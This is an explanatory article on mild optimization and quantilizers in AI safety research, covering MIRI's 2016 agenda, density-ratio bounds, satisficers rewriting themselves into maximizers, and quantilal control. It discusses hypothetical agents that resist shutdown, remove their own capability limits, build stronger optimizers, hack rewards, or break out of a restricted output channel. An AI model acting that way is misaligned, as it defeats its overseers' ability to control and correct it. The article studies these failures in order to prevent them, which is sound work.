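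Mildness is not enough by itself either, because a plan can take little effort and still have enormous effects. The apprentice in the fable has to enchant only one broom if the broom can copy itself. When MIRI launched the programme in May, it presented mild optimization as a backup for impact measures on the grounds that large impacts are more likely to come from large efforts, and it acknowledged that this connection is imperfect. Yudkowsky wanted an agent to have both properties, together with a small goal that it can fully achieve. Each covers a failure that the others allow:

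| Property | What it limits | How painting one car could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A small, achievable goal | The reward for painting more cars | The agent goes to great lengths to make success slightly more certain |
| Low impact | Changes to the rest of the world | The agent searches for extreme ways to push its measured impact to zero |
| Mild optimization | How hard the agent tries | The agent finds an easy plan that happens to fill the galaxies with pink cars |

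### What existing methods lacked

Many AI systems in 2016 were mild only because they were too weak to optimize harder. Taylor and colleagues expected this kind of safety to disappear as systems improved, so they looked for existing methods that deliberately limit a system.

The closest general tool was regularization, which adds a penalty to a learning system's objective, usually to limit how closely the system fits its training data. Researchers had already used it to train agents whose behaviour is less extreme and more likely to carry over to new situations. Designers could in principle add a penalty for optimizing too hard, but they would need to measure how hard a system is optimizing, and nobody knew how. As far as Taylor and colleagues knew, nobody had tried to build such a penalty.

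The agenda mentions two related measures. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" scores an agent by how well it would do across a vast range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. This measures the agent's general capability, and a very capable agent might still be making little effort on the task in front of it. The other measure, empowerment, is how much information an agent's actions can carry into its own future situation. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out a serious weakness in this measure in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes has just one bit of empowerment, because it has two options. Yet if someone nearby is writing down everything an agent does, its empowerment is as high as possible, even if nothing else changes. They wanted to measure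 influence over the world, but a designer who used empowerment to limit optimization would have the same problem.

In early stopping, another machine learning technique, engineers stop training a model before it fits its training data as closely as it could, because a model that fits the data too closely does worse on new examples. Taylor and colleagues call this ad hoc mild optimization. The resemblance is close because accuracy on the training data is a proxy for accuracy on new data, which is what the engineers want. But engineers usually decide when to stop by testing the model on examples held out of its training. The designers of an agent that causes hidden harm have no such test, because they did not think to measure that harm.

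Makers of computer games also hold their programs back. The best chess programs are far stronger than people, so designers limit how many moves ahead the program searches to make the game more enjoyable. They want an opponent that challenges the player without crushing them, but this is hard to write down as a goal, so they give the program the simpler goal of winning and limit how well it can pursue that goal. The method works partly because a chess program can't get around the limit. A much more capable system might increase its own search depth or find another computer to do the searching.

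Taylor and colleagues saw more promise in quantilizers and repeated the worst-case justification from Taylor's 2015 paper. Their main criticism was that it is difficult to find a base distribution in which a random action from the top 1% is safe and will probably solve the task. They still thought quantilizers pointed in a useful direction, because the right assumptions about an adversary might make mildness part of the agent's goal. A chess program with a shallow search has no such goal and would search more deeply if it could.

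### The four research directions

One proposal was to find a suitable penalty on effort. In the sandwich example, suppose that having a sandwich is worth 1 and not having one is worth 0. Raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.9999% then gains the robot only 0.000999, so a penalty of 0.001 on the extra effort would make it prefer the simple plan. The penalty could be very small, but it would have to apply to the right thing.

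Deciding what to penalize is difficult. Taylor and colleagues suggest penalizing displays of high intelligence. They want the penalty to make the system finish the job quickly and with little waste, but a crude version might just make it act less intelligently. For example, the robot could lower its measured intelligence by dropping half of the ingredients on the floor. It would also still be a maximizer, with measured effort as part of its score, so it would have an incentive to look for kinds of effort that the measure misses.

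A more practical proposal was to build a set of games like the old Atari games, which researchers were already using to test learning systems. Each game would contain glitches that a player could exploit only through some particularly clever sequence of actions. Researchers could then compare designs by how well they score without using the glitches. Because the researchers would know where the glitches are, they could see at once when an agent uses one. The risk is that someone will design an agent that avoids only those particular glitches, while Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that generalize.

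The agenda also proposed extending quantilization to settings where designers cannot easily specify the base distribution. The last of its four directions for mild optimization relied on another part of the agenda, the work on averting instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do things that help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to stop people from shutting it down or changing its goal, and to acquire more resources, including computing power.

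This matters for mild optimization because the simplest way to make a system mild is to limit its capabilities. Designers could start with a weak system and gradually strengthen it until it does the job well enough. But a system that optimizes for better performance has an incentive to remove the limit by modifying itself or having another machine do the reasoning. Taylor and colleagues write that the problem would be much simpler without that incentive, because designers could choose a level of capability and expect the system to stay there.

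Taylor and colleagues did not know how to remove this incentive. Earlier work had focused on particular incentives, such as the incentive to interfere with an off switch, and even those designs had major shortcomings. One approach continued the 2014 agenda's work on letting people switch an agent's goals. The agent should have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, should have an incentive to keep the switching mechanism working, and should have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect that mechanism. No known design met all three conditions. Taylor and colleagues hoped that a design that met them might generalize to an agent with no incentive to change how much computing power it has, which a limit on capability would require.

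Yudkowsky had made a similar requirement part of the problem. In his March 2016 list, a solution has to capture what people mean by not hunting for every loophole in a definition of low impact. It also has to be reflectively stable, meaning that the agent will not approve of building a system that optimizes harder or replacing itself with one. He thought the second requirement was the key to the problem. He doubted that researchers could study it with existing learning systems or simple test environments, because such systems do not build other agents. He expected most progress to come from mathematical analysis of idealized agents with unlimited computation. The Atari games would therefore test for loophole hunting but reveal little about whether an agent stays mild when it could build something stronger.

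Neither kind of work had produced results the team could present that summer. Taylor's talk went into technical depth only on ambiguity identification, where the team had some promising initial results.

### Comparison with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

A month before MIRI's paper appeared, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had published an agenda of their own. Amodei and Olah of Google Brain led the work, and Christiano was among its authors. Using the example of an office cleaning robot, Amodei and colleagues describe five problems:

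- The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects).
- It might close its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It might need more human feedback than people have time to give (scalable oversight).
- It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It might use habits from an office on a factory floor (distributional change).

The two agendas overlap a good deal, and their authors had discussed the ideas with one another. In a chart that MIRI published with its paper, impact measures roughly correspond to avoiding side effects, informed oversight to scalable oversight, and ambiguity identification to distributional change, but mild optimization has no counterpart.

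The closest proposal to mild optimization in *Concrete Problems* is a cap on the reward an agent can receive. Amodei and colleagues thought a cap could discourage gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, but noted that it would not stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes, which earns an ordinary reward with near certainty. To limit side effects, they also suggested starting from a policy that is known to be safe but does the task poorly, and then improving on it. This is close to the idea behind quantilizers, where Taylor's base distribution has much the same role as the safe policy. Amodei and colleagues gave no rule for how far the improvement may go, whereas a quantilizer sets a limit through $q$.

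The difference in coverage reflects a difference in method. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could study experimentally in existing systems, and they proposed experiments for each. They observed that MIRI had worked on some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and with little attention to modern machine learning. Taylor and colleagues accepted that *Concrete Problems* was more concrete. They had deliberately chosen broader and less explored topics and spent less time on ways to build on existing research. Mild optimization is one such topic, since the problem hardly arises in systems too weak to optimize very hard.

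Christiano raised a more basic objection in comments on Yudkowsky's list. In his preferred design, an agent learns which steps its user would approve of. If the user says "paint all the cars pink", the agent takes this as evidence about what the user wants and avoids plans with huge side effects because the user would reject them. He thought most of the problems on the list were considerations that would affect the user's judgement, so a learning system could learn them from the user. He was willing to work separately on whichever parts turned out to be especially hard to learn, but he found it strange to begin there.

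If an agent could learn its user's judgement accurately enough, mild optimization might not need to be a separate research problem. Yudkowsky's argument for a second line of defence still applies, because a learned standard, like a measure of impact, can contain mistakes. An agent that searches very hard for plans its user would approve of is likely to find some that the user would approve of by mistake.

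## The objection about the base distribution

Taylor's theorem doesn't help designers find a base distribution they can trust, and Taylor and colleagues called finding one the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from the distribution has to be safe, and a draw from its top 1% has to have a good chance of solving the task. These requirements conflict more as the task gets harder.

### What a hard task costs

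Suppose that every action either solves the task or fails, and that the proxy utility ranks every success above every failure. A random draw from the base distribution succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $d$. For any $q$ no smaller than $s$, a q-quantilizer then has

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{s}{q}, \qquad P(\text{disaster}) \le \frac{d}{q}$$

Near-certain success requires a $q$ of about $s$ or less, so the risk of disaster may rise by a factor of at least $1/s$. The table shows how safe the base distribution has to be if the designers want reliable success and will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

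| Chance that a random draw solves the task | Possible increase in risk | Highest acceptable chance that a random draw causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 times | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million times | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion times | 1 in a trillion |

Nobody could confirm the last figure by testing. To be 95% confident that disasters are rarer than one in a trillion, the designers would have to watch about three trillion random draws without seeing a disaster. At one draw per second, that would take about 95,000 years.

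Settling for a less reliable agent doesn't help. If the designers choose a $q$ of $100s$, the agent succeeds only 1% of the time and the limit on its risk is also 100 times lower, so the ratio of successes to possible disasters is still $s/d$, the same as for the base distribution. In the worst case, a quantilizer succeeds sooner than imitation would but causes just as many disasters per success. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum essay on building quantilizers from models that imitate people, similarly concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Taylor intended targeted-impact quantilization to soften this trade-off, but the essay could not identify where the improvement comes from and asked readers to explain it.

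A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate at all, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. On this view, they were never meant to make imitation safer. The defence is reasonable, but it does not cover the hardest tasks.

The actual risk can also be much lower than the limit. At $q = s$ the quantilizer draws only from the successful actions, so its risk is the share of those actions that are disastrous. If every cancer cure in the base distribution is harmless, the risk is zero however rare the cures are. But to rely on this, designers must know something about the successful actions, and much of the appeal of Taylor's theorem was that they did not have to know which actions are harmful.

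### Random actions and human actions

The simplest base distribution gives every action the same probability. One forum commenter points out that almost all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor instead of making coffee. If the task took 100 correct commands in a row, with ten to choose from each time, a random sequence would succeed once in $10^{100}$ tries. The cost bound would then be useless unless random commands caused disasters even more rarely than that.

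A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives another reason to avoid uniform distributions. Suppose an agent can choose between a small set of outcomes and a larger set that contains several copies of the small one. For example, an agent has many more possible futures if it stays on than if it is switched off. For most utility functions, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. The paper conjectures that the same is true of any base distribution that gives each outcome in the larger set at least as much probability as any outcome in the smaller one. Human behaviour might not meet that condition, because people often accept being stopped and rarely resist in any particular way.

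Human behaviour is also far more likely to solve the task. In the coffee example, if people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on their behaviour would do better, with at most four times their risk. Carey later ran tests with human demonstrations. But people who cannot cure cancer will almost never produce a cure by accident, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would need a tiny $q$. Another commenter described the problem as wanting a system to do something unlikely while restricting it to likely things.

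MIRI warned of a different problem, that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor had raised this in the 2015 forum post with the example of butterfly effects. Leaving home a minute later changes whom a person meets, and decades later the consequences might be enormous. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. Imitation then does no net harm on average. But hidden cost counts only the harm, so the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of 500, and the limit on a 0.01-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is 50,000. In the worst case, all of the top 1% comes from the harmful half, and the agent does 1,000 units of harm every time.

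If the proxy score is unrelated to these distant effects, they average out for the quantilizer as well. Taylor worried about a superintelligent system that could predict them, because its scores might then depend on them. Taylor left open how serious this would be in practice.

### A learned model of people

Nobody can write down the probability of every human action, so designers would probably have to train a model to imitate people. The quantilizer's guarantee would then apply to the model's behaviour, which may differ from how people behave. Suppose one in 10,000 of the model's actions is a mistake that no person would make. These mistakes can make up at most 1% of a 0.01-quantilizer's choices, but they could make up all of a 0.0001-quantilizer's choices if the proxy ranks them highly.

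Imitation can also fail at tasks the AI does well. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post on ways to combine imitation with maximizing, gives the example of a person and an AI who can both solve Sudoku puzzles. The AI can't solve them the way the person does, so its imitation of the person rarely produces a correct solution. If it had to fill 50 squares and had a 70% chance of matching the person's answer in each, independently of the others, it would solve about one puzzle in 55 million. A quantilizer based on this imitation would need an equally low $q$, even though the AI could easily solve the puzzle by its own method.

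The post considers relaxing the limit on the density ratio. It uses Rényi divergence, which measures how far the agent's distribution $S$ is from the base distribution $D$:

$$R_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \sum_a \frac{S(a)^\alpha}{D(a)^{\alpha-1}}$$

As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, this approaches the logarithm of the highest density ratio, and an agent that trades off its score against this quantity is a quantilizer. A finite $\alpha$ gives less weight to a very high ratio on a few actions, so the agent can solve more puzzles. But it may then fill in the grid in ways that the imitation almost never would, and the guarantee no longer holds. The post suggests that the person might also have to adapt, perhaps by solving puzzles in a way the AI can copy.

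A model of one person could be so accurate that it predicts a single action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to select among. If the model gives 99.9% of the probability to one action, a 0.01-quantilizer takes that action at least 90% of the time, even if every alternative scores higher. Avoiding the action completely would require a $q$ of 0.001 or lower, and with a perfectly confident model no value of $q$ would help. A less accurate model would give more variety, but the variety would come from the learning algorithm's errors, so the designers would learn little from it about what people do.

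The commenter who raised this objection considered having the person act unpredictably on purpose, but did not see how anyone could do it. Someone replied in the same discussion that people often miss a good plan because they don't think of it, so designers could vary the situation slightly and use the model to predict what the person would do in each version. They could list the options in a different order, make the room a little colder, or suppose that the person has just thought of a random word. This would produce a range of plans without asking the person to randomize. It can go wrong when the change is relevant to the decision, such as a colder room when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket. The second commenter accepted such problems in the worst case but expected the method to work in most cases. Modelling many people instead of one would also add variety. Neither method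 can produce a plan that nobody would think of under any of the variations.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a model of human text for the plan of a good and unusually capable person. This raises $s$ but also changes the base distribution. The model might imitate a biologist whose invention does great good but also makes engineered pandemics more likely. At a low $q$, the agent also draws on the model's least likely outputs, which might include those of a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. Later work tried language models as base distributions.

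A commenter on the essay proposed starting with a model of ordinary competence and feeding its better results back into it, so that its standard for a good result gradually improves. The same arithmetic still applies because the density ratios multiply across rounds. If each round keeps the best tenth of the model's output, nine rounds can increase the risk by up to a billion times relative to the original distribution. The designers could check the model after each round, which they can't do with a single large step. The essay's author did not find this very comforting, since there could be a continuous path from an average person to a dangerous system.

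Taylor's bound holds as long as the average hidden cost under the base distribution is finite, even if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. One commenter on the essay is therefore mistaken in saying that the guarantee disappears without a limit, but designers cannot then estimate the average from experience. For example, an action with a probability of one in a billion and a hidden cost of a trillion adds 1,000 to the average, and somebody who watched a million draws would almost certainly never see it.

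### Favouring actions with low impact

Designers could avoid modelling people by giving each action a weight that depends on its measured impact. One proposed measure of impact is how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. If each unit of impact halved an action's weight, an action with an impact of 20 would have about a millionth the weight of one with no impact.

Someone asked the proposer what advantage this would have over subtracting the same penalty from the score. One advantage is that a quantilizer, unlike a maximizer, would not exploit the same flaw in the impact measure every time.

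But low impact doesn't make an action useful. The twitching robot affects very little, so the base distribution may consist mostly of twitching, and $q$ would again have to be extremely low. Curing cancer has an enormous impact, so this weighting would make cures even rarer. The designers would also have to show that a random action from the new distribution is safe, even though the impact measure could miss some harms.

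### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short message?

The forum user itaibn0 argued that quantilizers fail because they are nearly equivalent to an idea MIRI had already considered, controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs. According to itaibn0, people at MIRI were generally not satisfied with that idea. A quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. This is about 7 bits for a 0.01-quantilizer and 30 bits for a $q$ of one in a billion.

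The argument compares the two agents in both directions:

- **The quantilizer does at least as well.** Take the best strategy that fits in $n$ bits. If the set of possible strategies is rich enough, about one random strategy in $2^n$ does the same thing, perhaps by typing the short program into a computer and then stopping. Everything in the top $2^{-n}$ of strategies is therefore at least as good, up to a constant factor in $q$.
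- **The optimizer does at least as well.** Use a fixed pseudo-random generator to produce a long list of strategies. One of the first few times $2^n$ entries will almost certainly be in the top $2^{-n}$. The optimizer can name that entry by its position in the list, which takes about $n$ bits plus a constant.

Commenters replied that everything depends on the base distribution. The original argument concerns random strategies, but a quantilizer doesn't have to use those. One commenter compared a 0.25-quantilizer based on people steering the coffee robot to a model of those people that receives two bits from a superintelligent system. Two bits that select among human attempts at making coffee can't do much, while thirty bits that select a computer program could specify something no person would do. The commenter added that the inner workings still matter, because a superintelligent system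 behind a two-bit channel might try to get out by attacking its own hardware.

The two agents are equivalent only in how well they score, so the equivalence does not refute the bound on hidden cost or show that the bound applies to the optimizer. With a fixed list, the optimizer always picks the same entry, whose density ratio can be far above $2^n$. If the list consists of $2^n$ fresh random draws each time, the optimizer is doing best-of-$2^n$ sampling, and its density ratio is at most $2^n$.

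The argument does show that the bound gives little protection when the base distribution consists of random programs. If a useful program takes 30 bits to describe and a dangerous one takes 25, any $q$ low enough to find the useful program reliably is also low enough to select the dangerous one, provided the dangerous one scores well. The agent would be safe only if the useful programs were much shorter than the dangerous ones, and there is no general reason to expect that.

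Sampling also gives a designer little selection for the computation it uses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that it gains only $\log(1/q)$ bits, so each further bit doubles the number of draws. The essay suggests that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation. A commenter thought designers might avoid much of this computation by training another model on the selected outputs.

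### Where the proxy stops working

So far, we have assumed that the proxy reliably indicates which actions succeed. In a 2017 forum post, Stuart Armstrong looked at how the proxy score and the hidden cost vary together. In the favourable case, most actions have mediocre scores and low costs, a smaller group has better scores and low costs, and a very small group has the highest scores and enormous costs. A quantilizer works if most of its top fraction lies in the middle group.

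Even in this favourable case, $q$ can be too high or too low, as in the earlier worked example. In a less favourable case, high scores come only with high costs, and no value of $q$ helps because the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

Armstrong also considered an agent that accepts every action whose score is within a set percentage of the best score. This avoids mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only harmful ones remain. In the worked example, the disastrous action scores 100 and the best ordinary actions score 10. An agent that accepts scores within 10% of the top would accept only the disastrous action. If the designers capped scores at 10, the same agent would also accept the good ordinary actions, and its chance of disaster would fall to one in 10,000.

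A cap helps only if safe actions can reach it. Armstrong suggested asking for a single paperclip, giving no credit for more, and leaving simple equipment for melting and bending steel within the robot's reach. People can then be fairly confident that a safe way to make a paperclip exists, and there are probably many similar safe ways. The designers raise $s$ in the earlier arithmetic by making the task easier. The approach works only if people can foresee a safe solution, so it is least useful for the problems they most need help with.

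Cutting off the very highest scores as well would remove the most suspicious actions in Armstrong's favourable case, but it would also lower the average score, as in the earlier example, and slightly weaken the worst-case guarantee. The band between the 90th and 99th percentiles contains 9% of the base distribution, so the density ratio is about 11, compared with 10 for the whole top 10%. An adversary could put all the hidden cost on the actions that remain.

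Whether designers who know how the proxy's errors are distributed should exclude the highest scores depends on that distribution and on how common good actions are. Suppose that one action in 1,000 truly deserves a score of 20 and one in a million truly deserves 30, while a glitch gives each of these scores to one worthless action in 100,000. About 1% of the actions that score 20 are then fakes, compared with 91% of those that score 30, so the designers should exclude the higher score. But if one action in 10,000 truly deserves a 30, only 9% of the actions with that score are fakes, and excluding it removes mostly genuine improvements. One commenter reported that a research team was testing cases like this. Designers with full knowledge of the errors could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there instead of choosing randomly, but the best percentile is sometimes very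 sensitive to small mistakes about the errors.

Trimming works for tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough and most of the danger comes from actions that score higher. But if only one action in a billion solves the task, and the proxy ranks those actions at the top, as it should, then removing even the highest-scoring millionth of the base distribution removes every solution.

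## The objection about reflective stability and repeated choices

Even if designers trust the base distribution, Taylor's bound applies only to a single draw, and one action can determine how an agent makes all its later choices. A quantilizer that can write software might build a maximizer and hand the task to it. It might also make a series of mild choices that together amount to an extreme plan.

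An agent is reflectively consistent if, given the chance to build a successor, it would accept one that decides as it does. It is reflectively stable if it would also reject successors that decide differently. A maximizer is normally both, because the successor with the highest expected score is usually another maximizer of the same utility function.

### From satisficer to maximizer

The argument that a threshold fails this test is older than the quantilizer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considered a satisficer that can rewrite itself, and compared a future in which agent $A$ maximizes $U$ with one in which it satisfices:

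$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid A \text{ maximizes } U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid A \text{ satisfices } U]$$

Wherever a maximizer and a satisficer would choose differently, the maximizer's choice has the higher expected utility, so becoming a maximizer doesn't lower the agent's expected utility unless somebody punishes it for being one. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold could also reach it by turning into a maximizer that carries out the same strategy. If the agent can easily edit its own code, rewriting itself this way may be the simpler plan.

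Readers objected that a satisficer whose current plan already meets its threshold has no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer meets the threshold, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which remaining a satisficer falls short. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, he offers her 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so her expected result is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10 and her expected result would be 9, so rewriting herself is the only plan that meets her threshold.

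Sally's problem arises because she decides one move at a time. If she could choose a complete strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. In this game, she would then behave exactly like a maximizer. Another commenter pointed out that such an agent still differs from a maximizer whenever several strategies are good enough, since it can choose among them by whatever rule it used before.

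Another objection was that Armstrong had modelled satisficing badly, and that being satisfied belongs inside the utility function, which should stop rising at 9. Armstrong answered that this just produces a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Such an agent has the pink car problem of going to any length to become slightly more certain of success.

Armstrong's title is slightly too strong. Outside cases like Sally's, a satisficer doesn't object to becoming a maximizer, but it doesn't want to either. Yudkowsky makes this weaker argument on the LessWrong page about mild optimization, where he says that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of others. He adds that the problem isn't limited to self-modification. Even a thermostat forces part of the environment toward a particular state, so an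 agent can add optimization to the world without building anything that looks like a second agent. At many steps in its own reasoning, an agent can also take the highest-ranked option as easily as a random good one.

### How the base distribution helps

Yudkowsky thought quantilizers might be a step toward stability. A quantilizer, he wrote, ["isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer"]: the same goes for building a more powerful optimizer in its environment. The limit on the density ratio shows why. Let $p$ be the total probability, under the base distribution, of all the actions that build a maximizer or turn the agent into one. Then

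$$P(\text{the quantilizer builds a maximizer}) \;\le\; \frac{p}{q}$$

If people in the agent's position would build a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. A satisficer has no such limit and may build a maximizer every time.

However, the quantilizer rarely draws plans to build a maximizer because they are rare in the base distribution, not because it inspects and rejects them. A discussion under *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* includes the case of a base distribution that is equally likely to build a quantilizer and a plain optimizer. The rule does not favour the quantilizer. If each has a base probability of 1% and the plain optimizer has the highest score, a 0.01-quantilizer builds the plain optimizer every time. This safeguard therefore depends on $p$ being far smaller than $q$.

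The harder a task is for ordinary methods, the larger the share of successful actions that involve building a maximizer. Suppose that building a maximizer has a base probability of one in a million and always solves the task as the proxy measures it. If ordinary methods solve the task one time in 10,000, about 1% of the successful actions involve a maximizer, but if they solve it one time in a billion, 99.9% do. In the second case, a quantilizer with a $q$ low enough to succeed reliably will almost always succeed by building a maximizer.

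A base distribution taken from human behaviour excludes some of the danger, since people have no quantilizer inside them to switch off, but it still includes building other systems. Yudkowsky remarks that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence eventually gets lazy and builds an AGI to do the work, because that takes only limited effort. Designers who imitate more capable people to make good plans more common may therefore also raise $p$.

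The bound also gives less protection over many decisions, even if the agent stays equally mild at each, because it only has to build a maximizer once. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 separate decisions and has a one in 10,000 chance of building a maximizer at each. The chance that it builds at least one is about 63%, compared with 1% if it sampled from the base distribution every time.

### Ten mild steps

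That calculation treats the decisions as unrelated. The risk can grow much faster when an agent's steps build on one another. If a quantilizer draws each action separately from the top fraction $q$ of what the base distribution would do next, each step can multiply the density ratio by $1/q$. For a sequence of $n$ actions,

$$\frac{Q(a_1,\dots,a_n)}{D(a_1,\dots,a_n)} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^n$$

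With $q = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the limit is ten billion, and an agent can reach it. Suppose building a maximizer takes ten steps, and at each step one action in ten continues the plan and has the highest score. An agent sampling from the base distribution would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts, while the quantilizer would complete it every time.

The agent can instead draw only once, from the top fraction of complete policies, which are rules that specify what to do in every situation it might meet. A 0.1-quantilizer over policies is at most 10 times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given policy, however many steps follow, so it completes the ten-step plan with a probability of at most one in a billion.

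Compounding is a danger only if the harm comes from a combination of steps, as when an agent builds something dangerous piece by piece. If an agent makes a thousand trades, and each has a hidden cost that does not depend on the others, the expected costs add up, and their total is at most $1/q$ times the total for the base distribution. Taylor had covered this case of independent choices.

Choosing a whole policy at once has a drawback. Suppose a task has ten steps, each action drawn from the base distribution has a 10% chance of being good, and the score is the number of good actions.

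| How the agent chooses | Average number of good steps | Highest possible density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the base distribution | 1 | 1 |
| It draws each action from the top 79% | 1.3 | 10 |
| It draws one policy from the top 10% | 2.8 | 10 |
| It draws each action from the top 10% | 10 | 10 billion |

For the same limit of 10, one draw over whole policies does better than ten separate draws, each of which would have to be very mild. With a thousand steps, each separate draw could discard only the worst 0.23% of actions. But the agent that drew a whole policy still takes fewer than three good steps out of ten. If the task needs all ten, the designers have to lower $q$, which brings back the problem of a hard task.

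It is also unclear whether the agent would keep to the policy it drew. Suppose it draws one in the morning and reconsiders at noon, taking the base distribution over the remaining steps and drawing from the top tenth again. Each draw multiplies the limit on its density ratio by ten, so the limit is now 100. If it reconsiders before every step, the limit returns to ten billion. A maximizer doesn't have this problem, because the rest of its best plan is still the best plan when it gets there.

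A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes how an agent could act one step at a time without this happening. The agent would draw each action from the original distribution over top policies, conditional on the actions it has already taken. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence in the single draw, so the density ratio stays at or below 10. In the example above, every policy with three or more good steps is in the top tenth. Once the agent has taken three good steps, any continuation keeps it there, so it behaves like the base distribution for the rest of the task, whereas an agent that had recalculated would keep trying for more good steps.

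This rule specifies how the agent can stay mild but gives it no reason to. Recalculating at noon scores higher on the proxy.

### Quantilal control

Sampling whole policies also takes a lot of computation, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy completed a version of quantilization that avoids this problem in finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated decisions in which the world has a limited number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state $s$ has a reward $R(s)$. The reward at step $n$ is weighted by $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

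The central assumption is a form of cost independence. The hidden cost is a penalty $P(s)$, never negative, that depends only on the state the world is in and adds up over time with the same weights as the reward. The designers supply a reference policy $\sigma$, which has the role of the base distribution, and assume that its expected penalty is at most 1. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the weighted share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. A quantilal policy is one that maximizes

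$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where $\eta$ says how much the hidden cost matters. The second term is the worst that an adversary can do, which is to put the whole penalty on the state where the agent spends the most time relative to the reference policy. The density ratio now concerns time spent in states instead of sequences of actions. An agent may make ten moves in an order that the reference policy would almost never follow, as long as this doesn't lead it to spend far more time in any one state.

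For example, suppose a robot moves freely between a corridor, where the reward is 0, and a workshop, where it is 1, and ignore where it starts. The reference policy spends 10% of its time in the workshop. With $\eta = 0.05$, staying in the workshop all the time gives a density ratio of 10 and a guaranteed value of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Copying the reference policy guarantees only $0.1 - 0.05 = 0.05$. With $\eta = 0.2$, staying in the workshop guarantees $-1$ and copying the reference policy guarantees $-0.1$, so the robot should copy it.

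In most processes, the dynamics prevent the agent from dividing its time however it likes, so a quantilal policy is not usually a draw from a top fraction of anything. With the weights above, there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state. It may need to choose at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do.

The policy is also feasible to compute. Earlier work had shown that linear programming can find a quantilal policy to any desired accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Kosoy then showed that an exact policy can be found in polynomial time too, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting. But the designers have to know the whole process in advance, including how much time the reference policy spends in each state, and a realistic description of the world would have an enormous number of states.

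The guarantee depends on what the states record. For example, two chemicals may be harmless separately but dangerous together. If the state records which chemicals the agent has bought, a reference policy that almost never buys both will spend almost no time in the dangerous state, and the formula heavily penalizes the agent for going there. If the state records only the latest purchase, the penalty cannot depend on the combination, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Recording more of the past solves this, but ten yes-or-no facts already give 1,024 combinations.

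Quantilal control deals with compounding for an agent that computes its policy once, but it doesn't remove the incentive to recalculate. In an ordinary decision process, the best policy is the same from every starting state, so an agent that recomputes it halfway gets the same answer. Under quantilal control, the worst-case penalty depends on the starting state, so an agent that recomputes from its current state may get a different policy, based on a new allowance for hidden cost.

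### Quantilizing the search for a safe distribution

In July 2018, Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, proposed applying quantilization to itself. If designers do not know which base distribution is safe, the system has to learn one. Learning is a search, and a search can exploit flaws in whatever standard guides it, so Demski proposed quantilizing that search as well. This requires a safe distribution over distributions, which the system also has to learn, and the same problem recurs at every level. The system would start out barely optimizing and ask people questions. Demski hoped it could learn one general concept of a non-suspicious way of doing things and apply it at every level.

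Demski presented this as a loose and fairly hopeless idea that he wanted to see worked out. People can judge whether a plan is suspicious, but judging a distribution over distributions of plans is much harder. They would have to look at typical and atypical members, and check that the code producing them wasn't pursuing some goal of its own. He thought this would take a massive advance in the tools for understanding AI systems.

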